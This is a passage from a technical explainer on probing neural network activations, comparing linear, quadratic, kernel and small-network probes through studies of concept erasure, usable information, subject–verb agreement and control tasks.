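Gupta and colleagues also list curved features that other researchers reported in 2025 and 2026, including a helix for numbers and curved surfaces for beliefs. A helix combines a straight axis with a circle. A linear probe can use the axis to tell large numbers from small ones. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, the probe can also tell last digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, because each group occupies half of the circle. It can't use the helix to tell odd numbers from even ones, because they alternate both around the circle and along the axis.

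### What remains after concept erasure

Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing a label, such as a person's gender, from activation vectors while changing them as little as possible. Many of these methods aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), one of the best known, achieves this with the smallest average squared change possible with an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). It makes the class means equal, so a logistic probe can't beat a constant guess, as on the two rings. The classes may still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe can use.

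*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE at layer 9 of an image model. Afterward, the original linear probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted one had 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Both linear probes recovered within two layers.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear guardedness doesn't make activations independent of the label, and that the guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser but doesn't automatically extend to new data. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers can partly recover protected attributes after earlier erasure methods have been applied.

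A linear probe can also miss a label because it is fitted to all the data at once. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes fitted separately within each class of the main task sometimes detected a label that seemed absent from the data as a whole. The four clusters show how this can happen. A linear probe on all the points learns nothing, but among the points with a positive first coordinate, the second coordinate gives the label.

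Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its method on short biographies, removing gender while trying to keep profession. Guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. After erasure, a neural-network probe got 55.6%, a kernel probe 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour probe 56.8%, while the same types of probe still predicted profession with 73 to 75% accuracy. On a second dataset, where guessing gives 50.1%, the three probes got 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%, in the same order. The nearest-neighbour probe was the most accurate both times, so a test with the neural network alone would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

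Erasure creates the gap between linear and nonlinear probes by editing the activations. It shows that activations can contain information about a label beyond the difference between the class means, but a linear probe can often predict the same label easily before the edit.

### Direct comparisons on ordinary labels

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared linear and nonlinear probes in 72 settings and found that the linear probe usually did better. They wrote template sentences about people and inserted paired markers such as "man" and "woman" or "young" and "elderly". The probes had to predict which group a sentence mentioned. The settings covered six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), four attributes (gender, race, religion and age) and three shares of sentences that contained a marker (10%, 30% and 100%). The remaining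 sentences mentioned no group and had random labels. Each probe had 300 examples and was scored by cross-validation, which tests each example with a probe trained on other examples.

On the same data, the kernel probe's median AUC was 0.068 below the linear probe's, and the neural network's was 0.015 below. The kernel probe never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, and the neural network did so in only four settings, by at most 0.035. Hai and Li also found that the linear probe detected a signal statistically distinguishable from chance in 69 settings, the neural network in 53 and the kernel probe in 46.

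The random labels limit every probe, linear or not. When 30% of the sentences have a marker, neither sentence has one in 49% ($0.7^2$) of the pairs that AUC compares, and no classifier can order such a pair better than chance. Even if a probe orders every other pair correctly, its AUC is at most

$$1-\tfrac12(1-0.3)^2=0.755$$

The linear probes in this setting had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.73. When 10% of sentences have a marker, the highest possible AUC is 0.595. This limit disappears when every sentence has a marker, but the linear probes then scored 1.000 for every model and attribute in Hai and Li's main experiment with 680 sentences, so a nonlinear probe had almost no room to improve.

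The nonlinear probes did worse because they overfit the small sample. Only 30% of the 300 sentences contain markers, so the other 210 have random training labels (slightly fewer after the cross-validation split). A flexible probe can bend its boundary to fit these labels, and another 300 sentences would have given a different boundary. This variation from sample to sample, known as variance, lowers the score on new sentences. A linear probe has less of it because it has fewer ways to fit the noise. A nonlinear probe does better only if it finds curved structure that raises the score more than the added variance lowers it, and words such as "woman" and "elderly" already separate the class means widely. Hai and Li's results therefore cover a common situation, with a few hundred examples and an explicit cue in the text, but they can't show how often less obvious labels form rings or XOR patterns.

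Hai and Li recommend trying a nonlinear probe only when the linear one falls measurably short of the predicted maximum. The neural network probe beat the linear probe in four cases, and three of those were on BERT, whose linear probes were furthest below that maximum.

### The curvature ceiling

Hai and Li also derived how much a linear probe loses when the classes lie on a curved surface. Suppose the centres of the two classes lie on a sphere of radius $1/\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature, at a distance $r$ measured along the surface. A hyperplane separates them along the straight line through the sphere, the chord, whose length is

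$$c(r)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\kappa}\sin\!\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa\,r}{2}\right)$$

However far apart the centres are along the surface, the chord is never longer than the diameter, $2/\sqrt\kappa$. If the points of each class scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ along the chord, the best AUC of a linear probe is about $\Phi\big(c(r)/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_w)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It can therefore never exceed about

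$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma_w}\right)$$

With a scatter of 1, the ceiling is 0.92 on a sphere of radius 1 and 0.76 on a sphere of radius ½. A flat surface has no ceiling, because the centres can move apart indefinitely.

In principle, a classifier that measures distances along the surface could do better. Hai and Li tested this on artificial spheres with noise in every direction, and neither the kernel probe nor the neural network recovered any of the loss. Even a classifier that had the sphere's exact position and measured distances along its surface got an AUC of 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. This is because, when noise scatters points equally in all directions around two centres, the best boundary is the flat one halfway between them. The nonlinear probes had the same limit as the linear one in this experiment, although Hai and Li write in their abstract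 that the ceiling is specific to linear probes.

The result depends on the class centres being apart, but the two rings have the same centre. The ceiling describes curved data in which each class is a patch of the surface, and it shouldn't be applied to classes that surround each other.

### Medical answers, viewpoints and languages

Other recent comparisons found small gains or none. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from wrong ones. They used four language models and wrote every question in four styles, from textbook prose to slang, giving 16 conditions. A neural network probe with 128 hidden units averaged an AUC 0.037 higher than a logistic probe at the same layer. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in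 15 of the 16 conditions, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mainly linear.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Each condition had 200 test statements, and the intervals for the linear probe were about 0.12 wide, so a real gain of 0.037 would usually be too small to detect. Mishra and colleagues note that overlapping intervals don't prove the probes perform equally well. They also compared the probes at the layer where the linear one did best, which favours it. Any nonlinear signal at that layer is probably small.

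Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a text about someone turning left and right in a room and trained probes to predict which of four directions the person ended up facing. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones on both models compared. With either kind of probe, accuracy was higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on images as well as text, than for LLaMA2-7B, and Qwen's accuracy rose through the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. A linear probe can therefore be good enough to rank models or layers even when it underestimates how much information each one holds.

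For some labels, linear and neural-network probes perform about equally well. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), probes identified the language of a text in six models, and the linear and neural-network versions differed by less than one percentage point on average. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on the dictionary form and the inflection of words, after allowing for what each probe could learn by itself. Neural-network probes had no advantage at most depths in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, and they often did slightly worse. Turkish was the exception, with neural-network probes doing better in several families of models.

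### Where in the network gaps appear

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes tends to be largest in early layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared them on small models that track a changing state, such as which brackets in a sequence are still open. At the layers where the state first became readable, a neural-network probe beat the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points. At the first layer of a model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the gap was about 6 points. The researchers infer that the early encoding is partly nonlinear and becomes linear in deeper layers. The "country" feature in BlueDot's classifier also became linear one layer after the gap appeared, but that gap was in the middle of the network.

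Gaps close towards the output partly because a transformer's last step is linear, as it is in the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio probed. Whatever that step uses must therefore be linearly readable. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested this by replacing the last step with a small neural network in a two-layer transformer, which they trained to divide numbers modulo 97. The nonlinear output reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in the training runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and only in those.

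Saurez and colleagues also prove that any feature a transformer reads through a linear step must lie in a fixed linear subspace. The proof assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't show that all features are. A transformer also has nonlinear blocks between the linear steps, and a feature that only those blocks use can have any shape.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word. In 5 of the 72 combinations of model and task, a neural-network probe could read the answer from the activations where two simpler readouts could not. One of these readouts applied the model's own output step to an earlier layer, and the other did the same with adjusted scales and offsets. The gaps appeared in both early and late layers. The probe did best at layer 2 of 32 for a question about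 capitals, and for first letters it did best at layer 38 of 42 in one model and at the last of 32 layers in another. Neither simpler readout was a newly trained linear probe, which might have closed some of these gaps, especially in the late layers, where the network is about to read out its answer linearly.

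## What do nonlinear probes measure, and which kind should one choose?

Each kind of nonlinear probe can draw only some boundaries, so its score on new inputs is a lower bound on what a better-suited classifier could achieve. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks a distinction. A quadratic probe, for example, separates the two rings perfectly but fails on a spiral of three turns.

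### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence into a definition. They start from a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors. Each predictor takes an activation vector $x$ and returns a probability for every label, and it can also guess without an activation vector, written $\varnothing$. Its loss, in bits, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. The predictive V-information is the lowest loss that the set can reach without the activation vector, minus the lowest loss it can reach with it:

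$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

With two classes of equal size, guessing costs one bit, so the value runs from 0 to 1. For the standard examples and the overlapping lines (one class from −1 to 1, the other from −3 to 3), it is:

| Allowed predictors | Two rings | Four clusters | Overlapping lines |
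|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One straight cut, any probability on each side | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Every function | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

Every linear measure gave the rings and the overlapping lines the same score, but a quadratic probe distinguishes them. The first two rows also differ, although both use a straight line. The best cut of the rings leaves only outer points on one side and a mix with 60% inner points on the other. Logistic regression can't express this, because its probability keeps climbing towards 1 on the mixed side instead of levelling off at 60%.

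Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to the set never raises the loss, with or without the activation vector. Nearly every practical probe can output the class frequencies, so the loss without the activation vector is the same for all of them. V-information then grows with the set, up to Shannon's mutual information, which it reaches when the set contains every function. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the usable amount is smaller for model families of limited size. If the predictors can't output the class frequencies, V-information can exceed mutual information. For example, if they could answer only 90% or 10%, a perfectly readable label with one bit of information would have a V-information of 1.6 bits, because the guesses without the activation vector would be so bad.

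A fitted probe's expected loss on new inputs can't be lower than that of the best probe in the set it was chosen from, so its score tends to understate even what that set could do.

V-information can rise from layer to layer, unlike mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption adds usable information without adding mutual information. In the same way, the four ReLU units that made the rings linearly separable raise the V-information for linear probes from 0 to 1 bit. This quantifies Alain and Bengio's point about the photograph of a lion. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a layer encodes a label so nonlinearly that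 its mutual information with the label is high but its usable information is low.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate from a finite sample. If no log-probability exceeds $B$ in size, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the estimate from $n$ examples is off by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak R_n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the set can fit random noise. A richer set therefore has a higher V-information and a less certain estimate. The guarantee is too loose for most probing studies. With 1,000 examples, probabilities between 1% and 99% and a confidence of 90%, the second term alone is about one bit, which is all the information a two-way label can have. It takes about 100,000 examples to bring that term down to 0.1 bits. In practice, researchers have to rely on held-out inputs.

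### Polynomial probes

A polynomial probe is a logistic regression on the coordinates and their powers and products, up to a chosen degree. Degree 2 is enough for both standard examples, because the sum $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is 1 on the inner ring and 4 on the outer one, and the product $x_1x_2$ is 1 for one cluster class and −1 for the other. Fitting the probe is still a convex problem, because the probe is linear in its coefficients.

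Using a polynomial probe means assuming that a low-degree boundary exists, and the probe can need many coefficients. In $n$ dimensions, a probe of degree $\ell$ has $\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$ coefficients. A degree-2 probe has 6 in the plane, 2,145 in 64 dimensions and 131,841 in 512. A degree-3 probe in 512 dimensions has about 22.6 million.

A quadratic probe has so many coefficients that it can fit random labels. It is a hyperplane in the space of all squares and products of the activations, so Cover's theorem applies there too. On the 2,048 channels at the end of ResNet-50, it has 2.1 million coefficients and could fit any labelling of that many images, provided their squares and products were in general position. A common remedy is to keep only the directions in which the activations vary most; the solver of the BlueDot puzzle, for example, kept eight. But the label may depend on a direction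 that varies little, which this step would discard.

Higher-order terms also let a probe vary how much computation it uses. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds them to linear monitors for harmful text, because a linear monitor can't use a larger computing budget or adapt to harder inputs.

Some probes are quadratic even though they aren't written as polynomials. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) studies a probe that fits a flat subspace through the origin to each class, then assigns a new activation vector to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it. This is also the subspace onto which the vector has the longest projection, and the squared length of a projection is a quadratic function of the vector's coordinates. The probe classifies the four clusters perfectly because each class lies on its own line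 through the origin, but it can't separate the two rings because both subspaces are the whole plane and every angle is zero.

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained image networks with some of the labels randomly replaced, then tested linear and quadratic probes on the correct labels. The linear probe did better in some networks, especially when many labels were wrong, but the quadratic probe did better in others, notably in the best layers of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. A quadratic probe may therefore do worse than a linear one even when neither has an obvious flaw.

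### Kernel probes

A kernel probe scores a new point by its similarity to the training points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial-basis kernel, which gives the score

$$s(h)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h-h_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ are the training points, $\alpha_i$ their fitted weights and $\sigma$ the width. With $\sigma = 0.5$, two points on the rings that are 0.25 apart have a similarity of 0.88, and points on different rings have a similarity of at most 0.14. A new point's score therefore depends mostly on the training points in its own ring. The probe needs no formula for the circle, and it would handle a spiral the same way.

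An RBF-kernel probe assumes that nearby points share a label, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Fitting it requires the similarity of every pair of training points, or 100 million numbers for 10,000 examples. If the kernel width is too small, each training point resembles only itself, so the probe memorises the labels and doesn't generalise to new points. If the width is very large, the probe behaves almost like a linear one.

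Choosing a width is harder in many dimensions. Suppose the rings have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 further dimensions. The average squared distance between two points then rises by 20, while the squared gap between the rings is only 1. At any width large enough to give the points noticeable similarity, the gap barely changes that similarity.

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used the kernel to study layers one at a time, five years before Alain and Bengio's linear probes. They computed the matrix of similarities between all the inputs at a layer and found its eigenvectors, ordered by eigenvalue. These are the kernel principal components, the main patterns of variation under the kernel. They fitted a linear classifier to the leading $d$ components and recorded its error, $e(d)$. A layer is good if the error is low for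 a small $d$. The theory is that a label that varies smoothly over the space shows up mainly in the leading components, while label noise spreads evenly over all of them.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel object that the result depends on the choice of $d$, the number of components. In the four-cluster example, for any width, the first component is the same for all points, the next two carry the two coordinates, and the fourth is the product of the coordinates, which is the label. With three components the classifier can do no more than a linear probe and has 50% accuracy, while with four it has 100%. In a toy example by Montavon and colleagues, the error was 50% with one component, 25% with two or three, and zero with four.

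On the rings, the number of components needed to separate the classes depends even on whether the final classifier has an offset. With an offset, one component is enough, because the leading component is larger on the inner ring, whose points are closer on average to all the others. The classifier in Montavon and colleagues' formula has no offset, and separating the classes without one takes six components at widths of 0.5, 1 and 2.

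At the other extreme, a Gaussian kernel on $n$ distinct points has $n$ independent components, and a classifier that uses them all can fit any labels. Montavon and colleagues, aware of this, required $d$ to be much smaller than $n$, plotted the whole curve instead of one value, and added a two-fold cross-validation error, which would stay at chance for random labels. So Ben-Shaul and Dekel's objection applies mainly to a single value at a fixed $d$, such as the one at $d=10$ that Montavon and colleagues used to compare networks.

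The analysis covered networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits or on 10,000 greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. With each successive layer, the kernel classifier needed fewer components to reach the same error. On the digits, a fully connected network separated the classes in its first layers, but a convolutional network, which processes an image patch by patch, did most of the separation in its last. On the photographs, the fully connected network separated the classes little until its last layer, while the convolutional network separated them gradually across its layers. Because the analysis used the same images the networks were trained on, cross-validation can show whether the kernel classifier overfits, but not whether the network has memorised the images.

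Later work removed the need to choose $d$. *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013) still kept a limited number of components, but *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) kept them all and instead varied the penalty on large weights. With a good representation, the probe solves the task even under a heavy penalty. A penalty also changes gradually, so it can't drop the one component that matters while keeping its neighbours.

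### Small neural networks

A neural-network probe has one or two hidden layers of its own. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception, compares linear probes with two-layer networks that have 256 ReLU units. Using such a probe assumes that a boundary with a modest number of bends can separate the classes. Two ReLU units are enough for the four clusters, because $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|$, which is 2 for one class and 0 for the other.

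On activation vectors with 4,096 entries, such a network has about 1.05 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Its training problem isn't convex, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes. Researchers usually limit overfitting with a penalty or by stopping training early, and the score then depends on these settings as well as on the layer. The fitted weights also give little information about the shape of the classes, unlike the coefficients of the quadratic probe in the BlueDot puzzle.

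### Lee and Kondor's argument for polynomials

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right family of probes from a principle. Suppose two language models give identical outputs for every input. Each model's last step multiplies the final activation vector by a readout matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The proof assumes that each readout matrix has full rank, meaning it has as many independent rows as the vector has entries, so the scores determine the vector. Since both models give the same scores, each model's final activation vectors are a linear function of the other's, plus a shift if the readout has offsets. The proof also assumes that the activation vectors span every dimension.

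Outputs therefore determine the final coordinates only up to an affine change, which can rotate, stretch, skew and shift them. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so for every probe of the original activations, it should also contain one that gives each input the same score after an affine change. In terms of V-information, the amount of usable information should stay the same after such a change.

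Some natural probes fail this test. A probe limited to the single product $x_1x_2$ separates the four clusters. After a 45° rotation, the label depends on a difference of squares and the product is zero at every cluster centre, so the probe fails. A probe limited to $x_1^2+x_2^2$ separates the rings, but it fails when stretching one axis turns them into ellipses. The values of a fixed-width Gaussian kernel also change, because stretching an axis alters which points are neighbours.

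Lee and Kondor add a requirement of simplicity. The scores must form a linear space of finite dimension, which means that every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only such spaces of continuous functions that are stable under all affine changes are the polynomials up to some degree (and the trivial space that contains only zero). The proof has three main steps:

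1. Stability under shifts means that the space also contains the derivatives of its functions. In a space of finite dimension, this leaves only polynomials multiplied by exponentials such as $e^{\mu x}$.
2. Stability under stretching rules out the exponentials. Stretching $e^{\mu x}$ gives $e^{2\mu x}$, $e^{3\mu x}$ and so on, which are all independent, so no finite list could contain them.
3. Stability under skewing fills in the missing terms. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1+sx_2$ turns $x_1^2$ into $x_1^2+2sx_1x_2+s^2x_2^2$, and combining several values of $s$ isolates each term. One square therefore brings in every square and product, and their derivatives bring in the lower degrees.

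Linear probes are the case of degree 1, and the next stable family is the full set of quadratics.

The theorem is sound, but the requirement of a linear space does much of the work. A neural network with 256 hidden units is also stable under affine changes, because its first layer can absorb them. It fails only because the sum of two such networks needs up to 512 units, so the networks don't form a linear space. The same is true of the probe that Lee and Kondor recommend in practice. To avoid the cost of the full quadratic, they use a rank-1 probe, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

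$$f(h)=\alpha\,(u\cdot h+a)(v\cdot h+b)+w\cdot h+c$$

The sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2, so rank-1 probes don't form a linear space either. The rank-1 probe is a good idea because it is small and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the theorem doesn't single it out.

Affine symmetry is also exact only at the final layer. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so no choice of weights can make it produce an arbitrarily rotated copy of its activations. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker or approximate symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes. This limits the argument in the early layers, where nonlinear probes tend to matter most.

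### Tests of the degree hierarchy

Lee and Kondor tested probes on the XOR pattern. They mapped pairs of ±1 values into 64 dimensions with a random affine map, and the probes had to predict whether the two values in a pair were equal. Over five runs, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a full quadratic probe had 1.000. This is the four-cluster example in a larger space. The linear probe fails because the two classes have equal means.

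Their circular parity test extends the pattern to higher degrees. It places $2N$ points evenly around a circle with alternating labels. With $N=2$, these are the four clusters. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, a probe of degree $N$ was 98.5 to 99.5% accurate on held-out points, and one of degree $N-1$ was at chance. On a circle, a polynomial of degree $N-1$ changes sign at most $2N-2$ times, but the labels change $2N$ times. The lower-degree probe does no better than chance because every power and product of the coordinates up to degree $N-1$ has the same average in both classes, so logistic regression has nothing to fit.

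Quadratic probes therefore also miss some class distinctions. Within the plane of the twelve-month circle, a probe would need degree 6 to separate even-numbered months from odd ones, and a quadratic probe would score 50%.

Lee and Kondor also tested the hierarchy in Pythia, a family of small language models. They trained linear probes for the individual statements in text such as "A is true. B is false.", then fitted polynomials to the probes' scores. "A and B" needed degree 1, "exactly one of A and B" needed degree 2, and the parity of three statements needed degree 3, at all six layers tested in each of two models. The individual probes were already perfect at every layer, so the required degree reflects the logic of the question and gives little information about the network.

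### Subject–verb agreement

The most informative test uses grammar. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is an XOR pattern across two words. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as part of speech, number and tense. Applying them to the subject and to the verb gave 60 scores per pair, and three kinds of probe then had to predict agreement from these scores. The researchers took the two words of each pair from different sentences, so that the probes couldn't use the sentence as a clue. The table gives the AUC on test pairs, with the AUC on training pairs in brackets:

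| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 (0.732) | 0.819 (0.995) | 0.901 (0.927) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 (0.750) | 0.855 (1.000) | 0.930 (0.959) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 (0.754) | 0.872 (1.000) | 0.955 (0.967) |

The rank-1 probe gained 16.8 to 20.0 points over the linear one. The full quadratic probe can express everything the rank-1 probe can, but it did worse on the test pairs because it overfitted, with 1,830 features for 4,000 training pairs and an almost perfect fit to them. The linear probe scored almost the same on training and test pairs, so more data wouldn't have helped it. It still scored well above 0.5, probably because the four combinations were not equally common. If plural subjects with plural verbs are rare, a line that misclassifies them can still score fairly well.

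Lee and Kondor chose this task because its answer is a product of two features, and the 30 linear probes had already extracted those features. A rank-1 probe was the ideal choice, so the gain is close to the most one could expect. A probe that multiplied matching coordinates of the raw activations, instead of using the 60 scores, had an AUC of only 0.694 to 0.723. Most of the benefit came from first reducing each word to a few meaningful scores.

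The advantage disappears for a single property. When distinguishing singular from plural words in Pythia-70M, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 after 38 seconds of training, while a full quadratic probe reached 0.917 after 44 minutes. With 768 dimensions or more, the full quadratic was too computationally demanding to fit. A quadratic probe limited to the 64 directions with the most variance did worse than the linear probe in all three models. In the largest, it scored 0.855, against 0.929 for the linear probe. For combinations of three properties, such as a singular noun that is the subject, degree-2 terms added 0.2 to 2.0 points of AUC, and degree-3 terms added at most another 0.1.

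A degree-2 probe also beat a linear one on a safety task with the XOR pattern. Lee and Kondor wanted to flag cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Given one score for the request's risk and one for refusal, the rank-1 degree-2 probe had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for the linear probe.

### Choosing a probe

The probes differ in size, in whether the fit has a single optimum, and in the best accuracy they can reach on the standard examples:

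| Probe | Fitted numbers for 4,096 dimensions | Single optimum | Two rings | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 | yes | 50% | 50% |
| Rank-1 product | 12,292 | no | 88% | 100% |
| Full quadratic | 8.4 million | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian kernel | one per training example | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Network with 256 units | 1.05 million | no | 100% | 100% |

The rank-1 probe can't fully separate the rings because a product of two linear scores can't form a circle. Its best boundary is roughly a parabola that encloses the inner ring but also 24% of the outer one. The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, since a sphere in 100 dimensions takes 100 products. A rank-1 probe suits a label that depends on how two features combine, and a full quadratic suits one that depends on distance from a centre. Both need the number of dimensions to be small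 enough for the available data, and using scores from existing linear probes as inputs is one way to reduce it.

Lee and Kondor also measured how much each probe depends on the coordinates. They applied 20 random affine changes to 29-dimensional activations from Pythia-70M and refitted the probes each time. The rank-1 probe and the full quadratic both averaged an AUC of 0.985, varying by 0.001 and 0.004 respectively, while a neural network of similar size averaged 0.848 and varied by 0.188. The network can represent the same boundary in any coordinates, so its variation must come from training. Better training might reduce it, but a low AUC from a single run of a small network is weak evidence that a layer lacks a nonlinear signal.

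It makes sense to start with a linear probe, then try a quadratic or rank-1 probe on a reduced set of dimensions, because if one succeeds, it also shows the shape of the classes. A kernel probe or a neural network is more useful for checking for structure that degree 2 can't reach, such as a spiral or alternating months. The researcher should choose among the probes on validation data and report the chosen probe's score on separate test data, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If none of them beats the linear probe, the layer may still contain a more complicated boundary, but these probes are unlikely to find it with only a few hundred examples.

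## When a nonlinear probe succeeds, does the credit belong to the network?

A quadratic probe separates the four clusters without error even in a layer that only copies its input, because the probe does the multiplication itself. The main objection to nonlinear probes is that a strong enough probe solves the task by itself, so its score describes the probe more than the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a layer loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from that layer.

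### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the objection a mathematical form. They studied BERT, a language model from Google that turns each word into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that the vectors $R$ reveal about a label $T$, such as a word's part of speech:

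$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the vectors, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains with them. The argument has three steps:

1. By the data processing inequality, BERT's vectors reveal no more about the label than the sentence does.
2. BERT almost certainly never gives two sentences the same vectors, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. In principle, some function can therefore recover the sentence from the vectors.
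3. Applying that function is also processing, so the sentence reveals no more than the vectors do.

The two amounts are therefore equal. The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps its inputs distinct, whether or not the network is trained. An unrestricted probe with unlimited data would get the same score on all such layers and on the raw text. Its score would depend on the language (for example, on how often a sentence leaves a word's part of speech ambiguous) and not on the network.

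Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. The loss of any fitted probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Under this framing, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the layer encoding the answer.

On this view, the linear probe is limited on purpose. If every layer holds the same information, what remains is how easily a probe can extract it, and that question only makes sense for a probe with limits. The linear probe's 50% on the two rings is the correct answer to a narrower question, whether logistic regression can use the distinction. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a legitimate goal and urge others to define it rigorously. They knew of only one possible attempt, V-information.

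Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal one. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so the sentence context added 0.16 bits of information. In six of the 11 languages, BERT appeared to give no more information than fastText, or less. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because its vectors determine the word. The probes had failed to learn everything from a finite sample. Even these probes, which were as strong as the researchers could make them, measured a mixture of information and ease of extraction.

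### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed testing how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word in a newspaper corpus had. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a verb, for instance. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives the results for ELMo's first contextual layer:

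| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small gain on the real tags isn't evidence of nonlinear structure. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, didn't make the neural network probe more selective, but shrinking it to 10 hidden units did. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, scoring 71.2% on them.

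Nonlinear probes did better on a second task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. A bilinear probe, which combines two words' vectors through a matrix, found 91.0% of these words after tuning for selectivity, and the best neural network probe found 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about syntax, and that a nonlinear probe may be the better choice in that case.

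Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though speakers have to memorise much of a language.

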